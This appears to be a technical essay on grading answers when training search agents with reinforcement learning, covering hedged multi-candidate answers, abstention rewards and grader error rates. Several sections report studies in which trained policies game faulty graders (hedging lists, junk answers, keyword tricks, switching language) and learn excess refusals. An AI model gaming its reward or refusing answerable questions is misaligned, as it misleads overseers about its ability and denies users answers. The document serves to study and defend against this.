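The model gave several answers about twice as often as the pipeline found several right ones. The pipeline surely missed some, since it used only six attempts from each of five agents on these test sets, so hedging doesn't explain the whole difference. But the arithmetic predicts this difference for a policy that adds any candidate at least 17% as likely to be right as its first.

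Some responses also list far more answers than the average of 1.51 per question suggests. On MuSiQue the average was 2.26, although only 6.9% of responses had more than three answers. For both figures to hold, those responses must have averaged about eleven answers. Under the A²Search reward, a list of eleven that contains the one stored answer still receives 0.67.

### Why 1/k is the limit

When a question has a single right answer, the 1/k rule is the most generous one that never gives hedging a higher expected reward than committing. Partial credit for a list works like a judge's acceptance rate, so listing k equally likely candidates beats committing to one whenever the credit is greater than 1/k. At exactly 1/k, the two have the same expected reward. If the candidates are not equally likely, committing to the most likely one is strictly better at that credit.

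Statisticians call this rule discounted accuracy and use it to evaluate classifiers that may return a set of labels when the data do not single out one. A set of k labels scores 1/k if it contains the true label, which is the average score for picking one label from the set at random.

Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá argued in 2012 that this undervalues an honest set of candidates. Suppose one doctor says that a patient has one of two diseases, and another picks one of the two by coin toss. Both have the same discounted accuracy, yet most patients would prefer the first doctor. The three researchers proposed scales on which a pair containing the right label earns 0.65 or 0.80 instead of 0.50. Answer-level F1 gives such a pair 0.67, close to the lower scale, and the A²Search reward gives it more than 0.80.

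Their argument works well for evaluation, because browsing answers are easy to check and a person who receives two candidates can usually find the right one in a few minutes. In training, though, the agent could have done the same check itself, and any credit above 1/k can reward it for not doing so.

The 1/k guarantee also concerns expected reward, but GRPO does not use rewards directly. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth names two candidates, one of them right. Under the 1/k rule it gets a reward of 0.5, but its advantage is about 2.65, the same as for a reward of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the discount whenever the hedged answer is the only one in its group with any reward. A list of five that included the right answer would get a reward of 0.2 but the same advantage, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. On hard questions, GRPO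 could therefore reinforce the lists that the 1/k rule should discourage.

The simplest remedy is a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide. The advantage is then 0.44 for the pair and 0.88 for a correct single answer. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such a method in *Long-MDR* to train research agents that work with text and images. Their model judge scores answers anywhere from 0 to 1, because many reference answers are lists or descriptions that an agent may get partly right. Repeated verdicts on the same answer varied slightly, and Tai and colleagues did not want division to amplify those differences. Skipping the division also preserves the gap between a full reward and a discounted one.

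A judge with a continuous scale still needs a rule for wrong extra candidates. If it gives "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl" 0.7 because the answer seems mostly right, that score is higher than the answer's F1.

### DeepSearchQA's two versions of F1

DeepSearchQA's published rules for single-answer and set questions are slightly inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues write that F1 on a single-answer question is either 1 or 0. But their general formula gives an F1 of 0.67 to "Brazil and Italy", their own example of a hedged answer about who won the 1994 World Cup, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1.

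The judge prompt does not resolve this. Under it, the judge lists the "excessive answers" in any response, but no instruction sets the score to 0 when a response to a single-answer question has one. NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher* describes the metrics in the benchmark's official starter code. Excessive answers lower precision and therefore F1, and the description has no exception for single-answer questions. EvalScope, an evaluation tool that reimplements the same judging procedure, uses F1 as its main score and also mentions no exception.

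The code therefore probably scores "Brazil and Italy" at 0.67. The benchmark's "fully correct" rate avoids this problem because it counts any response with an extra answer as a failure. That makes it a better measure than F1 of how often an agent settles on one answer.

The choice matters more when someone turns the benchmark into a training environment. Harbor, which packages DeepSearchQA as a set of agent tasks, adapts the starter code and writes a reward field and a separate "fully correct" field. Before training on the reward field, a developer should check how it scores a hedged answer.

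NVIDIA's own scoring scale is even more lenient. A response with every expected answer and at least one extra gets 75 points out of 100, however many extras it contains. The agent with three possible stadiums would average 50 points by naming one, 60 by naming two and 75 by naming all three. NVIDIA uses the scale for evaluation, where this leniency does little harm.

The agent also doesn't see the answer type in DeepSearchQA, according to EvalScope. The wording usually makes clear whether a question calls for one answer or several, but when it doesn't, an extra answer may be an honest attempt to be complete.

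### Paying an agent to abstain

An unsure agent hedges partly because the usual reward gives it nothing for admitting that it does not know. If abstaining instead earns a positive reward r, while a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the agent does better to abstain than to commit to an answer whenever its chance of being right is below r.

*To Answer or to Abstain*, a paper on training search agents to decline questions, shows how hard it is to choose r. Zhang and colleagues first tried a fixed abstention reward. When they trained a model without first preparing it on example searches, a reward of only 0.05 led it to decline 99.9% of questions. Without the reward, it answered 49.3% of questions correctly.

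They attribute the collapse to declining being much easier than doing a search with many steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed too. If every other attempt in a group fails, an abstention gets the same advantage whether r is 0.05 or 0.9. Even a tiny reward can therefore have a large effect on a policy that mostly fails, as policies tend to do on hard browsing questions.

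Preparing the model on 5,000 example searches prevented the collapse. With r = 0.2, it declined 23.9% of questions. Its precision, the share of attempted questions it got right, rose from 55.9% with no abstention reward to 64.9%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then made the reward depend on the question. They measured how often an earlier version of the model, trained without an abstention reward, answered each question correctly. With p for that share, and 0.05 as its minimum, abstaining earned

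1 − p^γ,

where a smaller γ encourages the agent to attempt more questions. At γ = 0.2, their preferred setting, abstaining pays 0.13 on a question the earlier model got right half the time and 0.45 on one it almost never solved. A further adjustment lowers the payment when the model declines too many questions in a training batch and raises it when the model declines too few.

The prepared model then reached a precision of 66.2% and answered 52.9% of all questions correctly. Its precision was slightly higher than with the fixed reward of 0.2, and it lost much less accuracy.

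These experiments measure refusals and accuracy, not hedged answers, so the case for abstention as an alternative to hedging rests on arithmetic. Rewarding abstention works only if the grader already handles lists well. When the judge accepts half of hedged answers, the earlier agent with five candidates earns 0.20 by committing to one and 0.30 by naming all five. An abstention reward must exceed 0.30 to stop that agent from hedging, which also discourages every committed answer with less than a 30% chance of being right. If the judge rejects every list, or gives a list of k answers at most 1/k credit, hedging never beats the best single answer. The developer can then set the abstention reward, r, based only on how sure an agent should be before it answers.

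### Matching the rule to the question

When a question has exactly one right answer, the grader should reject responses with a second candidate. A developer who wants to give some credit for narrowing the search can award up to 1/k for a response with k candidates, preferably with a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation. In both cases, the grader has to count entities instead of names.

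When a question has several known answers and asks for all of them, answer-level F1 is the better choice. The 1/k rule extends to such questions as precision, the share of offered answers that are right, but precision alone gives an agent full reward for naming one correct answer and stopping. F1 also rewards finding the rest, and it sets a reasonable threshold for guessing. If an agent gives only the two answers it is sure of, out of three, its F1 is 0.8, and adding a third raises its expected score only if that answer has more than a 40% chance of being right. Softening the penalty for wrong answers, as the A²Search reward does, lowers that threshold and encourages long lists.

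The hardest case is a question that may have right answers besides the stored one. Suppose there are two valid answers, and the agent has found both but can't tell which is stored. If the grader rejects every list, the agent scores 0 for naming both and 0.5 on average for picking one, so the policy learns to leave out half of what it found. Under the 1/k rule, its expected score is 0.5 either way. The 1/k rule is therefore safer when a question may have more than one right answer, because it doesn't penalize the complete answer and still gives an unsure agent no reason to hedge.

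It is better to check before training which questions have more than one right answer. A developer can use a pipeline like A²Search's and either store the additional answers or drop the questions that have them. Dropping them would have removed 19% of Zhang and colleagues' questions and left more than 40,000, for which a strict rule is much easier to defend.

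## What each kind of grading error does to training

The judge will sometimes misapply whatever rule a developer chooses for lists of candidates. Training can tolerate many wrong verdicts if they are random, but far fewer if they depend on something the policy can change, such as how many names it puts in an answer.

### Errors that fall at random

The formula given earlier for a measured score also describes the average reward in training. Write FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, and suppose that both are fixed, so that every wrong response has a chance FPR of being accepted and every right one a chance FNR of being rejected. If the policy is right with probability P(correct), its expected reward is

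P(correct) × (1 − FNR) + (1 − P(correct)) × FPR,

which rearranges to

FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × P(correct).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often, and each gain in accuracy raises that reward by 1 − FPR − FNR times the gain. With both error rates at 10%, a right response earns on average 0.8 more than a wrong one, instead of 1. The training signal is weaker but still favours right answers as long as the two rates sum to less than one. If they sum to exactly one, the verdicts carry no information, and if they sum to more than one, training favours wrong answers.

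*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on Python programming. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO and flipped the pass or fail verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first try. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

| FPR | FNR | 1 − FPR − FNR | Problems solved after training |
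|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still improved when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost nearly all its ability once the rates of rejecting correct programs and accepting incorrect ones added up to more than 100%. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors below that limit only slow training down, so the runs with grading errors would eventually catch up with the run without them. Their runs were too short to show whether this happens.

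The third and fourth rows have the same multiplier, 0.3, but false positives did more damage. GRPO's division by the standard deviation offers an explanation. In Rad and colleagues' derivation, the average advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by

(1 − FPR − FNR) / standard deviation of the rewards.

When the policy gets a question right 5% of the time, a perfect judge and a large group give a gap of about 4.6 between the average normalized advantages of right and wrong answers. A false-negative rate of 20% lowers the gap to 4.1, but a false-positive rate of 20% lowers it to 1.9, because accepting wrong answers increases the spread of rewards. When the policy gets a question right 95% of the time, the effects are reversed: false negatives lower the gap to 1.9 and false positives to 4.1. Developers train browsing agents mostly on questions the policy rarely gets right,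 where false positives do more harm than false negatives even if both are random.

Other experiments also found that training tolerates many random errors, with exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty graders. In one of them, from 2025, Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which left a multiplier of 0.4, so a positive multiplier does not guarantee that training will succeed.

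The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they reverse the rewards of a whole group or of individual responses within it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems. When they reversed the rewards of a whole group 20% of the time, the model's late validation score stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890, though given the variation between training runs, the loss could be nearly three points. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it, so the update still points the right way four times out of five. In a comparison of two runs, reversing the rewards of just 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

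### Errors that depend on the answer

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error random if it depends only on whether the response is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or the response. Accepting hedged answers and rejecting correct aliases are both systematic errors. The policy controls how many candidates an answer names, so training can increase the number of false positives even if the judge doesn't change. Judges most often reject aliases they don't know well, such as former names of buildings, unusual transliterations and names of obscure places.

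Egashira and colleagues studied systematic grading errors by training two small models to add and subtract decimals and building specific flaws into the grader. With a flawless grader, the share of right answers rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Random errors at moderate rates delayed this rise but did not much change the final share. A grader that rejected right answers written in a common mathematical format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

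Systematic false positives were worse. One grader accepted answers that were close to the right number, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every response in a group then received the same reward, and the model stopped improving well short of the result with a flawless grader. Another grader accepted any response containing the word "python", and the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a flawless grader.

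The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right number. This grader made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it produced a worse model, probably because it pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

A hedged answer is more like a near miss than like the word "python", because the agent still has to search well enough to include the right candidate. Its searching would therefore more likely stop improving than collapse. The result could still look like a collapse to the person asking, since an agent that always hedges never gives a definite answer.

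Some systematic false positives are harmless because the policy can't do anything to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe such a case from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which incomplete tests let some wrong programs pass. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the accepted errors did not become more common over 800 steps. Which wrong programs passed depended on the gaps in each problem's tests, whereas a policy can hedge on every question.

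Problem difficulty also affects whether a policy exploits a judge's mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems using judges that compared its answers with a reference, some of which accepted junk such as a single bracket. The model came to rely on junk answers only on hard problems, where an accepted junk answer received about 2.6 times the advantage it received on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues had first trained the model to produce such answers occasionally, and without that preparation no junk answer took over within 300 steps. Hedging probably needs no such preparation, since DeepSearchQA shows that agents already add wrong candidates to some of their answers.

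Plesner and colleagues saw a similar decline without building in a flaw. They replaced the program tests with a model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score under the real tests was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of what they should have, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The researchers did only one training run per judge and did not identify a particular trick that the policy had learned.

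A policy can also adapt to false negatives. In the most extreme of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A browsing agent whose judge often fails to recognize older names might learn to give the current name or both names, as in Response C, "Joe Robbie Stadium, later called Sun Life Stadium". Either habit would be harmless, but an agent can't see which name the question writer stored, so it can't avoid every missed alias this way.

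### Which errors carry over to new questions

A wrong verdict does limited damage if the policy learns from it only how to answer that one question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured how much of the effect of different grading errors carries over to questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and about as many new ones for testing.

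The table gives the effect of each error on new questions as a share of its effect on training questions.

| Grading error | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers picked by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejecting the same right answers as a strict judge | 26% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

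The first row helps explain why random false positives do so little lasting harm. The models memorised the wrong answers that the grader had accepted, but those answers had no shared pattern to apply elsewhere. A model can, however, give a long answer to any question. When the grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, long answers spread to new questions in all 8 runs. Yue and Vance did not test hedged answers, but a model can also list candidates for any question, so a policy rewarded for lists in training would probably write them elsewhere too.

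When false negatives fell on a recognisable kind of question, the model learned to refuse other questions of that kind. A strict judge rejected eleven of Llama-3.1-8B's twelve correct answers to training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it named about 94% of the refused capitals correctly, so it had not forgotten most of them.

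They confirmed the cause by setting the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand in an otherwise fairly lenient grader. The model refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Those twelve verdicts are 1.6% of the training set, so errors on them would barely change the overall error rate. A judge that consistently rejects former names of stadiums could be just as hard to spot.

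The models in these experiments answered from memory, whereas browsing models can search. The abstention reward also made saying "I don't know" score higher than giving an answer that the judge was likely to reject. Under a reward of 0 or 1 with nothing for abstaining, a policy would not gain by giving up on a kind of name.

The judges that caused the harm did not see a reference answer either. When Yue and Vance showed the reference to one of them and left it at its normal threshold, the trained models refused none of the capitals they had known. But when they tightened the same judge until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers, its rejections carried over to the trained models despite the reference, although the effect on former-state capitals was smaller than with judges that had no reference.

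String matching against a reference caused a different problem by rejecting right answers. On one question set, it rejected 37–39% of them, across all kinds of question. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and four of six runs with the other model ended with it answering "I don't know" to every question. A browsing judge given the reference is therefore safer than one without it, but only if it accepts most of the right answers.

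### A lenient and a strict judge compared

This example uses assumed rates to compare the two errors. As before, the agent's best candidate has a 0.20 chance of being right, and a list of five has a 0.60 chance of including the right answer. Suppose that 30% of right answers use an alias and that both judges accept every right answer that uses the reference name.

The lenient judge accepts 99% of aliases and 40% of the hedged answers that include the right candidate. Committing to the best candidate then earns

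0.20 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.99) = 0.199,

and listing all five earns 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The strict judge accepts 85% of aliases and 2% of hedged answers, so committing earns 0.191 and listing earns 0.012. The table adds two judges that are lenient in one respect and strict in the other.

| Judge | Aliases accepted | Hedged answers accepted | Reward for committing | Reward for listing five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
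| Lenient | 99% | 40% | 0.199 | 0.24 |
| Strict | 85% | 2% | 0.191 | 0.012 |
| Lenient on names, strict on lists | 99% | 2% | 0.199 | 0.012 |
| Strict on names, lenient on lists | 85% | 40% | 0.191 | 0.24 |

The strict judge misses some aliases, which lowers the reward for a committed answer by about 4%. The lenient judge's mistakes reverse the order of the two strategies, so the policy gets more reward for hedging than for committing to one answer. The third judge is the best of the four and could be realistic, because recognising an alias and counting candidates are separate tasks. The judge can be prompted to do both by grouping names by entity before counting them.

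Missing aliases does not by itself make hedging more rewarding than committing to one answer. If the strict judge rejected every alias, committing would still earn a reward of 0.14, more than ten times as much as listing. However, the acceptance rate above which the full list earns more than committing would fall from about a third to 23%.

A test on ordinary answers could easily make the wrong judge look better. Suppose the policy hedges in 1% of its attempts when training starts, always with the full list. The lenient judge misjudges 0.3% of responses and the strict judge 0.9%. The lenient judge also does better on the random-error formula, with a multiplier of 0.994 compared with 0.955. Its false-positive rate is only 0.3% at this stage because there are so few hedged answers to accept, but the rate rises to 24% if the policy learns to hedge every time.

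The average reward would rise from 0.199 to 0.24, which would look like progress, but the share of questions that the agent settles would fall from 20% to zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training does not help detect errors that the grader accepts. To tell whether an agent has become better at searching or at hedging, a developer needs verdicts from a source other than the judge.

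All of these rates are assumptions. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents with faulty graders, so nobody has yet measured whether a browsing policy would shift from giving one answer to listing several, or how quickly.

### The best case for leniency

A policy might never discover the lists that score higher than a single answer. With the five candidates used earlier, the lenient judge gives an average of 0.14 for naming two and 0.18 for naming three, both less than the 0.199 for committing to one. Only lists of four or five score higher. A policy that at first occasionally names two candidates would learn to stop hedging, and the lenient judge would then be the better one because it recognises more right answers. This depends on the judge accepting lists of every length equally often. If it accepted 60% of pairs, naming two would average 0.21, and the policy could learn to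 hedge more easily.

False negatives also do more damage on hard questions than their average rate suggests. Suppose the policy is right 5% of the time and makes a group of eight attempts at each question. About 34% of groups contain at least one right attempt, and five out of six of those contain exactly one. If the judge rejects that attempt, every reward in the group is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question in that step. On an easier question, other right attempts would probably still earn the reward.

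A judge that misses an alias once will probably miss it every time. The strict judge in the example rejects 4.5% of right answers overall, but if the pages an agent finds always use the unfamiliar name, these could be all the right answers to 4.5% of the questions. Longer training would not help with those questions. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about a grader that rejects everything in one subject area, where the policy gets no useful signal.

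When a judge rejects a correct alias, training may even penalize the right answer. Suppose two of eight attempts name the right stadium, one by its reference name and the other by an older name. If the judge accepts both, each gets an advantage of about 1.73. If it misses the alias, the first gets 2.65 and the second gets −0.38, the same as an attempt that names the wrong stadium.

Evidence that this matters in practice comes from other tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. Unlike a browsing judge, that grader had no reference answer and had to solve each problem itself. They also cite training results from *TinyV*, in which Xu and colleagues built a mathematics checker that uses a small model to re-examine rejected answers. The re-examination raised the trained policy's score from 51.82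 to 54.46 and added about 6% to the time per training step.

These are good reasons to accept more names for the right answer, but not to accept responses that list several candidates. A developer could copy the *TinyV* approach and send the strict judge's rejections to a second model that knows more aliases, but that model should receive only responses with a single candidate. If it also received the rejected lists and accepted 40% of those that include the right answer, the combined acceptance rate for such lists would rise from 2% to 41%, and naming all five candidates would again earn more reward than committing to one.

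## Testing a judge before training and watching answers during it

The comparison of lenient and strict judges used assumed acceptance rates. A developer can measure a real judge's rates before training by having it grade answers whose correct verdicts are known. These measurements can go out of date because training changes what the policy writes, so the developer also has to check which answers earn reward during training.

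### A test set with seven kinds of answer

The test needs many questions and seven answers to each. For the stadium question, they could be:

| Kind of answer | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | "Sun Life Stadium" | accept |
| Alias | "Joe Robbie Stadium" | accept |
| Two names, one place | "Joe Robbie Stadium, later called Sun Life Stadium" | accept |
| Hedged, with the reference answer | "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl" | reject |
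| Hedged, without the reference answer | "the Orange Bowl or Tampa Stadium" | reject |
| Vague answer | "a football stadium near Miami" | reject |
| Plain wrong answer | "the Orange Bowl" | reject |

Giving the judge the exact reference answer and a plainly wrong one tests whether it works at all. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judge models of that time the reference answer word for word, and some sometimes rejected it. Llama-2 70B also accepted many irrelevant replies such as "Yes" and "Sure", although it agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers.

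The other answers help locate a fault. A judge that accepts the alias but rejects the answer with two names for the same place is probably counting names instead of places. A judge that accepts a hedged answer only when it contains the reference is finding the right name and ignoring the other one. A judge that accepts both hedged answers is worse, since a policy could get reward for a list that doesn't include the right candidate.

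*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes FactForm, a grader that gives some credit to both hedged and multi-candidate answers. It starts from a score of 0.25 for any answer that offers several candidates. Feng, Zhang and Chen built it to study how well models state their confidence. If used as a training reward, it could favour listing several candidates over committing to one whenever the best candidate had less than about a one-in-four chance of being right.

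A developer should also vary the hedged answers. Some should name five candidates instead of two, some should put the right name last, and some should give a main answer with a fallback. If abstaining earns reward, the test should also include refusals and near-refusals. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and a human annotator agreed on only 84% of abstention labels. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labeled the answer an abstention and the annotator did not.

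Constructed answers need no separate labelling, because whoever writes them already knows which are correct. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports a test of a short-answer judge on 200 constructed answers, half equivalent to the reference and half not. The judge labelled 195 correctly. A person also reviewed 124 answers written by models and agreed with the judge on 120. This second check is necessary because a policy's real answers may be messier than any a test writer invents.

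Feng and colleagues reduced the amount of human labelling by first having all their graders score 998 answers. People then labelled the 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three other judges, plus 233 chosen at random from the rest. The random sample can reveal mistakes that all the graders share.

### Why one agreement figure is not enough

A judge that accepts lists of candidate answers can still look accurate on ordinary answers if few of them are hedged, as the earlier comparison of two judges showed.

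Published agreement figures also don't show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes. The legal judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but it was about five times as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, compares two judges that made mistakes on 5.0% and 6.2% of its questions. The first faulted a correct answer for containing too much information in 2 of its 77 mistakes, and the second did so in 16 of its 96. The second judge might therefore be more likely to reject Response C, which adds the stadium's older name.

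Averaging a judge's two kinds of error can hide how lenient it is with wrong answers. Feng and colleagues measured lenient error, the average score a judge gives to wrong answers, and strict error, the average score it withholds from right ones. A judge that could only accept or reject an answer had a lenient error of 0.027 and a strict error of 0.198. A judge that used a five-point scale had a lenient error of 0.071 and a strict error of 0.161. Their averages are almost the same, 0.112 and 0.116, but the second judge's lenient error was more than twice as high.

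*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to use a human-labelled set to estimate the share of right answers that a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. These two rates are better than a single agreement figure, but a judge can reject nearly all the wrong answers in an ordinary sample and still accept lists of candidates, because most of those wrong answers name a single wrong entity. The developer should therefore report the acceptance rate for each of the seven kinds of answer.

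Thakur and colleagues broke down two judges' mistakes in this way, using a small model's answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often each judge rejected a wrong answer.

| What was wrong with the answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| It named a wrong entity | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| It named too many entities | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| It named too few entities | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| It was not specific enough | 33.9% | 23.3% |

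Both judges are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The second row also rests on about 24 answers at most, because only 2.7% of the 900 answers the researchers labelled had too many entities. Still, the rates within each column vary widely. A judge that almost never accepted a wrong name accepted most of the answers that weren't specific enough.

Developers do not always check for such differences, even when a judge sets the reward. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to grade an agent's answers during training. On 100 completed attempts, its verdicts agreed with human labels 89% of the time on whether the answer did what the user asked, 83% on whether its claims matched the tool results, and 81% on whether those results contained enough evidence. The researchers concluded that the judge was reliable, but they do not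 report how many disagreements were false accepts. The 11 disagreements on whether the answer did what the user asked would be a much more serious problem if the judge had accepted bad answers than if it had rejected good ones.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a judge prompt with an explicit rule for responses that give several different candidates, and reports 98.0% agreement between the judge and a human annotator on single-answer questions. That figure also combines all the responses, so it doesn't show how often the judge accepts lists.

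### How many test answers a developer needs

If a judge wrongly accepts no hedged answers in 200 trials, a developer can be 95% confident only that its false-accept rate is below about 1.5%. A judge with a false-accept rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of accepting none of n hedged answers, and with n = 200 that chance is 5% when p is about 1.5%. The upper limit after n trials with no false accepts is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 such trials. If the judge accepts 4 of 200, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%.

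Two hundred trials are more than enough to test a flat list in the five-candidate example, where listing raises the expected reward only if the judge accepts more than a third of the lists. Twenty trials with no list accepted would rule out acceptance rates above 14%. Fallbacks need a larger sample because they can raise the expected reward even when the judge rarely credits them.

These calculations assume that each trial is independent. Because a judge often repeats its mistakes on the same question, 200 hedged answers to 20 questions provide less evidence than one hedged answer to each of 200 questions. A full test would then have 200 questions and 1,400 answers, which are short enough that grading them takes little compute.

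The judge may also give the same answer different grades. According to AISI's *Model Grading*, documentation from the UK AI Security Institute, grader models' output often varies randomly by default, so grades on borderline answers can change between runs. Reducing the randomness helps but doesn't always remove the variation. The developer should use the same settings in the test as in training and grade each answer several times. If the judge accepts a hedged answer one time in five, and all eight attempts in a group end in that answer, there is an 83% chance that at least one earns reward.

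### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A flaw in the judge does no damage if the policy never writes the answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues combined the two in a measure called exposure, the number of wrongly rewarded responses of one kind to expect in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses of that kind × share of these that the judge wrongly accepts.

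They tested it in the mathematics experiments described earlier, which used a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and seven judges. Before most of the runs, they planted 14 kinds of junk answer in the policy's fine-tuning examples. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares between runs to separate how often the policy produced each kind of answer from how readily a judge accepted it.

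The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

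All 12 cases were on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. An accepted response gets a larger advantage there, and Lyu and colleagues give a formula for its size. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

One accepted response in a group of eight gets 2.47, while each of six accepted responses gets 0.54. (The earlier figure of 2.65 for a single accepted response comes from a slightly different definition of the standard deviation.)

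The exposure formula also applies to hedging. Suppose a training step has 256 responses, as in these experiments, 5% of them are hedged, and the judge accepts 20% of those. The exposure is 256 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 2.56 rewarded hedges per step. The 20% is a share of all hedged answers, including lists without the right candidate. If 60% of the lists contain it, accepting a third of those is enough to reach 20%.

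No kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. On hard problems, exploitation followed in 12 of the 13 runs where some kind of answer exceeded that level. An exposure of 2.56 would therefore be worrying, though the 1.92 threshold probably depends on the model and the training settings.

Exposure does not take into account how often the policy's other answers earn reward. In one follow-up run, Lyu and colleagues wrongly predicted that a certain kind of answer would take over. The judge accepted it 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% it accepted of the untrained policy's responses overall. A second score corrects for this. With s for the share of responses of one kind, f for the judge's acceptance rate for them and q₀ for its acceptance rate overall, the score is

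s(f − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀)).

For the hedged answers above, the score is 0.034 if the judge accepts 5% of all responses and zero if it accepts 20%. The same judge could therefore encourage hedging on hard questions but not on easier ones.

Before training, Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses to estimate how often the policy produced each kind of answer. Sampling that many would be expensive for an agent that makes hundreds of searches per attempt, but a smaller sample is still useful. If none of 300 attempts ends in a hedged answer, the true share is probably below 1%. At a 20% acceptance rate, this limits the exposure to about 0.5.

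Nobody appears to have tested whether exposure predicts hedging by a browsing agent. Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy for 300 steps. The junk answers made up only 19 of its 174,760 responses before the researchers planted them.

### When a tuned prompt does not carry over

After finding a weakness, a developer will usually reword the judge's prompt and run the test again. Several rounds of this can fit the prompt to the test questions without improving the judge's performance on new ones. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated software quality on a five-point scale. It matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

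Some of the drop may come from the labels, because engineers scored the 15 directories and a model tuned to match their scores graded the rest. A five-point scale also leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between accept and reject, so a judge of short answers may show a smaller drop.

Setting aside a third of the test questions before any tuning takes little effort. Wahi recommends fixing such a split at the start and looking only at the overall score on the reserved part, because studying its individual failures would turn it into tuning data. For a browsing judge, that score should still be broken down by kind of answer.

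*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions against assuming that a judge's error rates on one model's answers apply to another's. After 500 training steps, a policy may write quite differently than it did at the start, so the judge needs a fresh check on the new answers.

### What to watch during training

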